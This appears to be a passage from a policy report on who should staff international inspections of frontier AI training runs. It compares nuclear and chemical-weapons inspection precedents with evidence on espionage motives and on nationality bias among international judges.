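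This would discourage wholesale refusals, but not selective ones like Iran's in 2023. A government would still gain by rejecting the three reviewers most likely to find a problem and accepting seven others. A treaty could limit the number of refusals, or require each government to make them once a year, before anyone knew who would read which file. It could also require refusals to be published. The IAEA keeps designation confidential, which spares governments some embarrassment but makes it hard for outsiders to see a pattern of refusals by nationality.

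### The Syrian team of 2013

In March 2013 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a mission to investigate reports of chemical weapons use in the Syrian civil war. He chose a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead it. The other members came from the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and the World Health Organization. Russia had wanted Russian and Chinese experts on the team, but the UN itself reportedly decided, before the mission began, to take nobody from the five permanent members of the Security Council. Those states supported different sides in the war, so the rule treated both sides alike.

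The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later rockets hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside the city, and killed hundreds of people. From 26 to 29 August the inspectors interviewed survivors and doctors, examined the remains of rockets, and took samples of soil, blood and urine. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin, a nerve agent. About 85% of the blood samples tested positive. In its final report in December, the mission covered seven alleged attacks and found evidence of varying strength that chemical weapons had been used in five.

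So a team with no members from the great powers did difficult technical work quickly in a war zone, and most governments believed its findings. AI planners can take only limited lessons from this, for two reasons. First, the mission had to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who had done so, which would have been the most divisive judgement. Second, even with that narrow mandate and no Americans on the team, Moscow did not accept the findings, and a Russian deputy foreign minister called the September report one-sided.

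The other limit is expertise. Many countries have chemists who can identify sarin and its breakdown products, and the OPCW already had a network of approved laboratories. The mission could divide a sample between two of them and compare the results, so it lost very little by excluding Americans, Russians and Chinese. No laboratory test can measure how dangerous a model will be from its training plan. That judgement takes experience, most of which is in the United States and China, and a rule like the Syrian one would exclude both.

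### Bomb designs for weapon states only

For work on nuclear weapon design, inspectorates have done the reverse and relied on citizens of the weapon states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives that status to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which promise in its first article not to help any other state make a bomb. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons who studied a working design would gain the kind of help that the treaty forbids.

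The IAEA has used experts from nuclear-weapon states to examine weapons programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. After the Gulf War, they studied what Iraq had learned about building a bomb. The agency again added weapon-state experts to its team after South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed in March 1993 that his country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Libya gave up its secret programme in December 2003. It had bought drawings of a warhead, reportedly based on a Chinese design from the 1960s, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Agency staff from weapon states examined the drawings, which then went to the United States under seal.

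The reasoning is that a leak to a state that already has the secret gives it nothing new. A French expert who memorized the Libyan drawings would have taught France nothing, since it had been building more advanced weapons for decades. But the same drawings could have saved a state trying to build its first bomb years of work, because even a forty-year-old design can produce a working weapon.

Because only inspectors from nuclear-armed states may see weapon designs, most of the agency's inspectors cannot check the conclusions of the few colleagues who have seen them. Those few also come from powerful countries that the inspected state may distrust. British and Norwegian experts have tested in exercises whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead without learning its design, but inspectorates have not yet replaced the nationality rule with such methods.

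According to the Associated Press, Iran was refusing inspectors from nuclear-weapon states. IAEA officials told the news agency that experts from those states had knowledge of weapons research that the IAEA could not provide through training. In early 2007 Iran also held a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres, a form used in the core of a bomb. The IAEA had put the document under seal, but Iran would not give the inspectors a copy, so they could read it only in Iran. A weapons expert barred from the country could still study photographs, purchase records and other evidence in Vienna, but could not read the document.

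An AI review body would be in that position more often. If training files stayed at the developer's premises, as the MIRI draft requires for much of its review, an expert the government refused could contribute almost nothing remotely.

### Rivals and newcomers

A leaked training method can help a rival that already trains frontier models to catch up or move ahead. It can also enable a state or company that could not train such a model to do so. Iran and Iraq excluded inspectors from hostile states for reasons closer to the first risk, though neither was protecting a lead over America. The weapon-states-only rule addresses the second.

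For an American training file, the harm from a leak would depend on the reviewer's country roughly as follows.

| Reviewer's country | Gain to a rival | Spread to new holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Large, if Chinese developers lack the method | Small, since they already train frontier models |
| Neutral state with few chips | None, unless the reviewer or the state passes it on | Small at first, larger if the method makes training cheap |
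| Third country with its own developer, such as South Korea | None, unless someone passes it on | Considerable, since a company could use it soon |
| United States | None, unless China recruits the reviewer | None |

A government that worries most about losing its lead should exclude Chinese reviewers and accept Swiss ones, while one that worries most about dangerous models becoming available to dozens of countries should prefer Chinese reviewers. If the United States applied both rules strictly, it would exclude everyone except Americans, and there would be no international review. Nuclear inspectorates avoided this problem because they could draw on experts from five weapon states. When Iraq objected to Americans, the IAEA could still turn to French or Russian weapons experts. In AI, if the United States excludes Chinese reviewers, it cannot turn to another country with comparable experience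 of frontier training runs.

The nuclear rule also depended on the inspected country being less advanced than the weapon states. Iraq, South Africa and Libya had designs well behind those of all five. The United States has never accepted Russia's possession of warheads as a reason to let Russian inspectors study the design of its own current warheads. Frontier AI does not meet the condition, because a frontier training file comes from one of the leaders. Chinese engineers already know how to train a large model, but they may not know the particular scoring rule or data filter that an American company discovered last month.

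The condition does hold for smaller runs. If a company in Brazil or the Emirates submitted a plan well behind the frontier, American and Chinese reviewers would probably learn very little from it, but a reviewer from another country trying to build its own industry might learn a lot. The same is true of most files under the MIRI draft, which caps the size of runs. The draft's requirement for both American and Chinese approval looks much like the weapon-states-only rule. The precedent supports that requirement fairly well for runs below the cap, but gives much weaker support to a body that licensed the world's largest runs.

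How far a leaked method would spread depends on what else a newcomer needs to use it. Baker writes that designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple, and that the hardest step is getting the uranium or plutonium. For frontier AI, the scarce input is chips. If a Swiss reviewer took home the full method for a training run on 100,000 chips, Switzerland would not have the chips to carry it out. The case for excluding reviewers from neutral states is therefore weaker than it was for bomb designs, at least for the largest runs.

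Some of the most valuable secrets are ways to do the same training with fewer chips. Baker expects that the computation needed for high-risk AI could fall as algorithms improve. A method that cut the computation for a dangerous model tenfold would bring it within reach of many more countries and companies, and a reviewer could remember it. The argument for showing secrets only to staff from states that already have the technology is strongest for these methods. The argument for excluding competitors is also strongest here, because a rival with plenty of chips could use the saving to train a larger model.

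The two harms also fade at different speeds. A competitor gains little from a method once its own engineers have found or surpassed it, which may take only months. A newcomer can still use the old method, as a buyer could have used Khan's drawings forty years later. An American developer that had to open a two-year-old file to auditors might have less to fear from a Chinese reviewer than from one whose country was just starting to buy chips.

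## When do rivals inspect each other, and would that work for AI?

Rivals often inspect each other with their own staff instead of asking neutral states. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Utah. Brazilian and Argentine engineers still check each other's nuclear sites. The MIRI draft treaty would apply this approach to AI by requiring an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each large training run. The missile and nuclear-site inspectors could do most of their work without learning how the other side's technology worked, but AI reviewers could not.

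### Who inspects under existing treaties

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and two colleagues counted who does the inspecting in 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms-control agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance, so one treaty can contain several. They worked from an Alva Myrdal Centre database at a short research event in April 2026.

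In agreements between two states, the parties use their own inspectors in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty does it in 26%, and an existing outside body does it in the other 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same data, say one reason for the difference is that two states can manage mutual inspections, but a large group would have to coordinate hundreds of them. A government also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

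That second advantage may explain why treaty bodies and outside bodies are responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although they run only 21% of all the mechanisms. A state requests a challenge inspection when it suspects a particular violation. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to use their right to request these inspections when the suspect had a great power as its patron.

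The count can't be used to tell which kind of inspector works better. A clause that nobody used counts as much as one that led to thousands of visits. Negotiators also copied earlier treaties, so the 99 mechanisms are not 99 independent decisions. Talks that failed over staffing, as the test-ban talks partly did, are left out because they produced no mechanism to count.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, a leading example of mutual inspection, shows that a tally of such treaties reveals little about success. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that American officials said a Russian missile, the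 9M729, had a range within the banned 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The resident inspectors left in 2001, so the later dispute is not evidence that they did their job badly.

### Thirty Americans outside a missile plant

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gate, but they could not go inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, explains that the Soviet Union designated a plant in the closed city of Votkinsk for the Americans to watch because it had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed.

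The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was also shorter, at 2.87 metres against 3.07 metres, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister of their choice opened. These inspections let them tell whether a missile was banned without learning much about how a permitted one worked.

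The United States had no plant with the same problem, but the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor one for reciprocity. The Hercules Corporation's factory at Magna, Utah, had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987 but still made other rocket motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether any large cargo was larger than a Pershing II first stage. Hercules gave all its employees security training before the inspectors arrived.

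Most of the American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a contractor rather than the government. Hughes Technical Services supplied up to 23 of the 30 people there, including technicians, linguists and chefs. An AI inspectorate that also hired contractors might end up with staff from a direct competitor of the developer under review.

Disputes were fairly easy to contain because each government had inspectors on the other's soil. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that events at Votkinsk affected events at Magna. The worst dispute began on 1 March 1990, when a missile left the Votkinsk plant by rail. Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray it because the Soviets had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready for use. The railcar sat in a shelter in the American compound for eight days. Soviet officials then announced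 they were taking it away, and two more missiles left without a scan.

The Americans did get one canister opened, which let them see the missile inside. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both governments spent five days at the plant settling the procedures, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

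After the first year, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that inspectors from the two superpowers could work together professionally without compromising the host's security. The official history is also positive, but it comes from the On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), the Pentagon office that ran the American inspections. A successful theft of secrets might not appear in either account. Still, both governments thought the method good enough to use again. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons provided for similar monitoring at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States, according to DTRA, a US defence agency.

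Part of this method would transfer to AI quite easily, because chips, like missiles, have to pass through a gate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the parties jointly monitor the gates of data centres to see which chips go in and out, and estimates that this could be ready in less than two years. But these inspectors can't tell what a developer plans to do with the chips.

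### Engineers who inspect their neighbours

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is a closer parallel to expert review because its inspectors go inside the plants. The two countries set it up in 1991. Under military rule, both had built nuclear programmes that worried other governments, and Brazil had secretly worked on a weapon from 1975 until the late 1980s.

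In 2025, ABACC's 98 inspectors made 119 inspections of 75 facilities. Brazilians and Argentines inspect each other's sites. They audit the records, weigh material, take samples, and check that the plant still matches its declared design. Each country's laboratories analyse the other's samples.

The agency calls up specialists from their ordinary jobs when it needs a team, instead of keeping permanent inspectors. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer at the agency, described this system in a mid-1990s talk in Israel, published as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. The agency tries to pair an expert in nuclear accounting, who checks the books and measurements, with an expert in the type of plant under inspection, such as a fuel factory. The plant expert is more likely to notice an undeclared change in the design.

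ABACC also limits what its own officers know. Two officers, one from each country, plan the inspections. If the Argentine officer intends a surprise visit to Brazil's enrichment plant, he tells Marzo only that it will happen within the next month. The operator can delay the inspectors at the door for two hours at most. When an operator once refused to give inspectors some information, the complaint reached that country's president within days, and the agency got its answer a week later. Marzo said such a complaint at the IAEA might wait three months for the next board meeting.

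ABACC gets more expertise this way than many inspectorates do. Two of its directors, interviewed for *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022), said that its inspectors know the technology of the plants they visit in detail, which IAEA inspectors may not. The directors are insiders, but ABACC has also carried out thousands of inspections without a known case of diversion.

For AI, the same practice would provide the most skilled reviewers but also create the greatest risk of leaks. An engineer from OpenAI could probably judge a DeepSeek training plan better than almost anyone in Geneva. But if the engineer returned to OpenAI the following week, as an Argentine inspector returns to an Argentine plant, they would take knowledge of DeepSeek's methods with them. A ban on returning to the industry would reduce that risk, but the engineer's knowledge would start to go out of date.

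Dunlap's interviewees named three conditions that made ABACC possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence between the two countries, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. Confidence grew first among nuclear engineers and technicians, then spread to political leaders. The two presidents had allowed visits to each other's enrichment plants by 1988, three years before ABACC existed. American and Chinese AI researchers know each other's published work well, but their governments have not built comparable confidence. Marzo did not know what would happen to the system if relations between Brazil and Argentina turned bad.

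### The covered centrifuges

Brazil did not want foreigners to see everything, even with a friendly neighbour and an agreed system. In April 2004 it stopped IAEA inspectors from viewing many parts of the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende. It said the centrifuges had a commercially valuable design, with two magnetic bearings instead of one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil was reportedly worried that two hours' notice of a surprise inspection would not be enough time to cover the sensitive parts.

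In October, Brazil let IAEA inspectors see pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. The two sides reached an agreement in principle the next month. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said it would allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* criticized the compromise, warning that Brazil could stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors underestimated the plant's efficiency. The IAEA had already accepted covered centrifuges at a small pilot plant, but Resende would be able to enrich enough uranium for dozens of bombs a year, so a small error there would matter more.

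This dispute was with the IAEA, not Argentina, but it shows how nuclear inspectors can work around a secret. They can weigh and sample the uranium that goes into the machines and the uranium that comes out. They lose some certainty when panels hide the machines, but they can still do most of their job. Under the MIRI draft, reviewers must confirm that the training code uses only approved techniques. If the developer covered up the part of the code that contained a new technique, it would be hiding exactly what the reviewers need to check.

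| | Missile monitors | ABACC inspectors | Reviewers under the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they examine | Large cargo leaving one plant | Nuclear material, records and plant design | Training code, data and methods |
| What the host can keep from them | Everything that stays inside the plant | Some equipment, if the material still adds up | Very little that affects the run |
| Who else checks | Each side's satellites | The IAEA, which must reach its own conclusions | The technical secretariat and both powers' intelligence agencies |
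| What a dispute holds up | A shipment | A report on one facility | The run itself |

### Two signatures for every run

Article IV, paragraph 2(b) of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors "representing" the United States and China must be physically present at the training facility, and both must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either "may withhold approval or require modifications." The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require inspectors to give reasons. The word "representing" would presumably allow Washington to send a British or Indian engineer if it trusted one.

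The authors want each power to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction, with as little loss of autonomy as possible. An American government that doubted a Swiss reviewer's competence, or a Chinese one that doubted the reviewer's independence, would have its own expert in the room. The powers would not have to argue about which countries were neutral, and the reviews would draw on the two largest pools of expertise. The INF and START treaties, which Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, left verification to the parties.

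Requiring two approvals should catch more dangerous runs, but it would also stop more harmless ones. Suppose each inspector approves a dangerous plan with probability m and refuses a harmless one with probability f. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a dangerous plan with probability m², and at least one will refuse a harmless plan with probability 1 − (1 − f)². With m at 20% and f at 10%, two inspectors would approve 4% of dangerous plans and block 19% of harmless ones.

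The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Both inspectors would have learned from much the same published research and might miss the same danger. And if each inspector always approved their own country's runs, American runs would depend on the Chinese inspector alone, and vice versa. In the example, the share of dangerous plans that got through would then go back up to 20%.

Two inspectors could also agree that each will approve the other country's risky runs, and no neutral reviewer would have a vote to stop them. ABACC is less open to this suspicion because the IAEA inspects the same plants and has to reach its own conclusions. Marzo described IAEA inspectors who, to remain independent, insisted on bringing their own measuring equipment from Vienna, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. The MIRI draft lets its secretariat pause a run that shows worrying behaviour, but either the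 United States or China can veto the secretariat's decisions.

### Blocking a competitor

Inspectors could also use the right to refuse for commercial advantage, by stalling a competitor's run and citing caution. The MIRI draft would limit the damage because it bans most of the runs that could extend a lead. Each power would have much more to gain from delay if a body licensed frontier runs under the same rule. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused. A two-month argument over one file could use up a third of that time.

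Retaliation would discourage some of this. If the Chinese inspector stalled in California, the American could stall in Hangzhou, and the two governments might settle the matter as quickly as they settled the CargoScan dispute. But the railcar at Votkinsk was merely delayed for eight days. In AI, the country with fewer runs waiting would lose less if both sides stopped approving them, so it might let the dispute drag on.

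The power to require modifications is a subtler problem, because it lets an inspector demand that a developer drop its best technique. Such a demand can also reveal research done on the inspector's side. If a Chinese reviewer told an American company that a certain scoring rule tended to produce deceptive models, the company might reasonably infer that a Chinese laboratory had tried it.

A different draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let an executive council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, make most decisions by majority vote, so no single government could block them. The United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on decisions about their own AI industries. They may be less willing to agree to that than to a treaty that gives them a veto.

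### Unequal secrets

The missile treaty shows that inspection can be reciprocal even when the sites are not equally sensitive. The Votkinsk plant was assembling one of the most modern Soviet missiles, whereas the Utah plant had stopped making the motors relevant to the treaty. Moscow could accept this imbalance because the American inspectors stayed outside the plant. A difference in the value of each side's secrets matters far more when reviewers read those secrets.

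Suppose China learned enough from American files to save its developers six months of work, and the United States learned enough from Chinese files to save its developers two. Both countries would advance, but the American lead would shrink by about four months. The United States might still accept that loss to get a treaty, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information. If the two countries' methods were about equally good, the exchange would change the gap between them very little, though both would pull further ahead of everyone else.

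Nobody outside the companies can say how unequal in value the two sides' secrets are. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and model weights, which suggests that an American reviewer would learn less than a Chinese one. But Chinese developers have had to train with fewer chips, and an American company might greatly value knowing how they did it.

The threat of retaliation is also less credible against leaks than against obstruction, because leaks are harder to detect. The Americans at Votkinsk knew within hours that a railcar had left without a scan. But if a Chinese reviewer passed on an American developer's method, the developer might notice a similar result in a Chinese model a year later and be unable to tell whether the method was stolen or discovered independently.

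### Countries that inspect nobody

Under the MIRI rule, a Brazilian or South Korean company that planned a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show its code and data to both superpowers. Brazil would get no right to approve American runs in return. The inspectors might represent the company's largest competitors, and either could stop the run from starting.

In ABACC, by contrast, Brazil and Argentina had equal numbers of senior officers and seats on the governing commission, and they took turns leading the agency. In 2009 Brazilian experts made 58 visits to Argentine sites and Argentine experts made 60 to Brazilian ones, according to Inter Press Service. Two members can balance inspections this way, but a treaty with a hundred members could not give each one an inspector in every data centre.

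Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because of the two powers' influence and the offer of access to AI infrastructure. They also allow for other powerful states to join the agreement's governing council, which starts with only the United States and China. But a seat on the council would not add a signature under paragraph 2(b). Third countries with files well behind the frontier might lose few secrets, but it is harder to answer their political objection that the two countries that did most to create the danger would decide who else could build AI.

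### Laws that stand in the way

Even if both governments wanted mutual review, they would have to change their own rules first. Under the Commerce Department's rules on foreign nationals, letting a Chinese citizen read an unpublished American training file would count as an export to China, which might need a licence. The rules might also affect American reviewers, because telling a Chinese developer how to fix a training plan could count as releasing American technology.

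The United States has accommodated foreign inspectors before. Its export regulations include a licence exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues also cite a 1998 law that Congress passed to make American companies comply with that convention. An AI treaty would need similar provisions, and AI companies might oppose them. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

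China has its own barriers. Its state-secrets law requires people who handle classified material to get permission before traveling abroad, and since 2020 its export rules have restricted recommendation algorithms and some speech technologies. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

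Beijing could easily lift such limits for treaty inspectors. Washington would worry about what Chinese inspectors reported afterwards, because an inspector who represents a government is supposed to report to it. A treaty could restrict the report to a yes or a no, but the United States would have no way to know what else the inspectors said in Beijing, and China would have the same problem with American inspectors. Belfield thinks that fear of Chinese espionage, general hostility and the dispute over chip exports make an inspectorate of American allies more likely than one that includes China. Such a body would avoid the problem of rival inspectors, but Chinese training runs would go ahead without its approval.

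## Are reviewers from neutral states less likely to leak or take sides?

Reviewers from neutral states are probably less likely to leak or take sides, but nationality is a weaker guide than governments tend to assume. International judges favour their own country when it is a party to a case, and a Swiss or Singaporean reviewer's government is not racing to build the best AI model. People in every country also betray secrets for money or out of resentment, though, and neutral states have their own reasons to please Washington or Beijing.

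### Why people give away secrets

Known leaks by international inspectors are too few for statistical analysis, so the best evidence comes from studying people who spied on their own government. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a report from the Pentagon research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 American citizens who committed espionage or related offences up to 2015. They include people convicted in court and some others, such as defectors, against whom there was clear evidence.

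Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 37% acted only or mainly for money. Another 35% had what Herbig calls divided loyalties, meaning they put another country or cause before the United States. Resentment, usually about a job, was the main motive for 15%, and 10% mostly wanted to please somebody, such as a lover or a friend. Among those who started in the 1980s, money accounted for 63% and divided loyalties for 18%.

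Herbig also recorded the foreign ties of the recent group.

| | Born in the United States (44 people) | Naturalised citizens (23 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divided loyalties among their motives | 13 | 17 |
| Foreign relatives | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign business or professional connections | 19 | 20 |
| Foreign cultural ties | 14 | 20 |

About three-quarters of the naturalised spies had divided loyalties, compared with 30% of the native-born, so origin is related to motive. But 13 of the 30 people with divided loyalties were born in the United States, and some spies had no family connection to the country they helped. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife spied for Cuba without pay for three decades because they admired its revolution. He often memorised information at work, which would also be the easiest way for an AI reviewer to smuggle out a method.

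We can't use these figures to estimate how likely a Swiss or Chinese reviewer would be to leak. Everyone in the sample was American, and nearly all of them got caught. Herbig had no comparison group of people who knew similar secrets and kept them. The researchers also had to infer motives largely from press reports and court papers, and Herbig accepts that ranking those motives is subjective.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, tried to estimate spying rates by birthplace. It counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, but more than half had broken arms-export rules, many by sending weapons to Mexican criminals. Without those cases, a native-born American had about a 1 in 25.8 million chance of becoming an identified spy in a given year. For someone born in China, the chance was about 1 in 614,000, or 42 times as high. But more than a third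 of the 276 people who spied for China, counting the arms cases, were born outside China, and 65 were native-born Americans.

The 42-fold difference probably overstates the effect of birthplace. The Cato Institute compared the spies with the whole population, but people born in China are more likely than most to work in laboratories and technology companies, which have secrets to steal. Investigators have also looked especially hard for Chinese spies. Cato notes that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries, such as Israel and France, or deal with them quietly. A neutral state's spies could be missing from the data for the same reason.

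A low rate of leaking would also not be very reassuring if one leak did most of the damage. The Cato analysis cites the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who estimated that without industrial spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. Relatively few pieces of high-quality information accounted for the gains.

Spy recruiters sometimes lie about whom they work for. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sold secret information about American arms sales to Taiwan to a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo. Kuo came from Taiwan, and Bergersen believed the information was going there, but Kuo was passing it to China. Intelligence officers call this a false flag, and it could work well on neutral reviewers. A Swiss reviewer who would never knowingly help Beijing might still discuss the work with someone posing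 as a researcher from a European institute.

Herbig found that coercion had almost disappeared as a motive among Americans, partly because few of them still had relatives whom a hostile government could threaten. But a Chinese reviewer whose whole family lives in China could still be coerced through them.

### What governments can make their citizens do

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends, especially to Chinese citizens abroad. Defenders of the law point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights, but a Chinese reviewer in Geneva could hardly count on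 an independent court in China to uphold a refusal.

The law matters less than it seems to for an inspector who represents the Chinese government, as under the MIRI draft, because that inspector would take the government's instructions anyway. It matters more for a Chinese citizen whom an international body hires as an independent official, because the official's contract would forbid taking instructions from any government, while Chinese law might require it.

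Changing citizenship solves only part of the problem. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese engineer who settles in Zurich and becomes Swiss loses Chinese citizenship and no longer has a citizen's duty under Article 7. But the Chinese government could still put pressure on the engineer's parents if they live in Shanghai.

American citizens have no equally general duty to help intelligence agencies, but their government can compel testimony and records. A federal court can order an American living abroad to come home and testify, and can punish a refusal. The FBI can demand certain customer records from companies with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval in advance and usually bars the company from disclosing it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud companies must hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or order, even if the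 data are stored in another country.

These powers are narrower than the Chinese ones, and Americans can challenge them in independent courts. That would only slightly reassure Beijing, since foreigners abroad have few rights under American surveillance law. A reviewer's nationality also offers little protection if the review body is careless about suppliers. If an all-Swiss team stored Chinese training files with an American cloud company, the CLOUD Act would put them within reach of American law.

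### Spying behind a neutral name

For decades governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug. Switzerland's neutrality was part of the appeal. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had it sell many customers weakened machines so that American and German codebreakers could read their messages. More than 120 countries used Crypto AG equipment, among them Iran, India and Pakistan. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020.

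Most of the staff did not know whom they really worked for. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the weakened machines. Honest Swiss employees gave the operation its cover. A review body with sincere reviewers could have the same problem if an outsider had supplied their computers or placed one agent in the office that handled the files.

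A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak devices. Swiss intelligence later benefited from this knowledge but for years did not properly inform the ministers responsible. So a reviewer could be monitored by an intelligence service that takes sides, even if the reviewer's government is sincerely neutral.

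Crypto AG was a private company with hidden owners, whereas member states would monitor a treaty body's hiring and budget. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, apparently because they suspected the company's Western connections. Its apparent neutrality convinced countries with weaker intelligence services, but an AI treaty would have to satisfy the two countries with the strongest ones.

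The UN inspections in Iraq are the best argument for excluding a power's own nationals. UNSCOM, the special commission disarming Iraq, borrowed specialists and equipment from governments, especially the United States. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden listening devices in the relay system for the commission's remote cameras and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders. The United States and Britain had already bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included the security units around Saddam Hussein that inspectors had been investigating. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. A ban on American staff would have excluded some of the people involved, but the commission would also have needed cameras and radios that no American agency had handled.

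### The Chinese researchers who already work in American laboratories

One argument against a nationality rule for reviewers is that American developers already let Chinese-born people work on their methods. Many researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, so a Chinese-born engineer may help write the training file that a treaty would forbid a Chinese-born reviewer to read.

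Developers can reply that an inspector would pose a greater risk than an employee. Companies check applicants' backgrounds, log what employees open and usually show them only part of the work. An employee with a home in California and shares in the company also has a lot to lose, and American courts can imprison employees who steal secrets. A treaty inspector might have immunity, would read the whole file, perhaps for several companies, and would then go home to a government that wanted the information.

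The case of Linwei Ding supports both sides. Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked as an engineer at Google while secretly building an AI business in China. Starting in 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Google's controls did not stop him, but they left a record, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A treaty inspector who memorised a scoring rule and flew to Beijing would have left no such record and probably would never have been tried.

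The reply is a good reason to keep out people who answer to the Chinese government, but a much weaker reason to bar everyone born in China. An American citizen who left China at eighteen and has spent twenty years in Seattle is subject to the same courts as any other American. Most AI companies also cannot vet applicants as thoroughly as a government does before granting a security clearance.

### How judges treat their own countries

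Evidence on fairness is better than evidence on leaks, because judges' votes and scores are public. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested whether a judge's vote depended on what the judge's home country had in common with each party. The court is the UN's main court and has decided disputes between states since 1946. It has fifteen judges from different countries, and a state that has no citizen among them may appoint a judge for its own case.

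Judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour the party closer to it in wealth. There was weaker evidence that they favoured states with a similar political system, and even weaker evidence that they favoured states with the same language or religion. Regional and military alignments seemed to make little or no difference.

The first result supports keeping American and Chinese reviewers from deciding alone on their own countries' runs. The other results are a problem for neutral staffing, because Switzerland and Singapore are much closer to the United States than to China in income per head, and Switzerland is also closer in its political system. If reviewers behaved like these judges, a team from the two countries might lean slightly towards American developers even though neither country belongs to an alliance.

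More recent work suggests that geopolitics matters too. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place each judge on a scale, then compared those positions with their home countries' votes in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along similar lines to their governments. Because the analysis leaves out unanimous decisions, it doesn't measure how often the judges agree.

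A reviewer deciding whether a new training method is too risky would have no agreed right answer, even if a technical file might leave less room for values than a legal dispute does. Bias seems to grow as judgements become more subjective. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared the scores that different judges gave to the same Olympic-level performances. In both ski jumping and figure skating, judges marked their compatriots higher than the other judges did. They also seemed to vary this favouritism with the stakes, the scrutiny, and how subjective the mark was.

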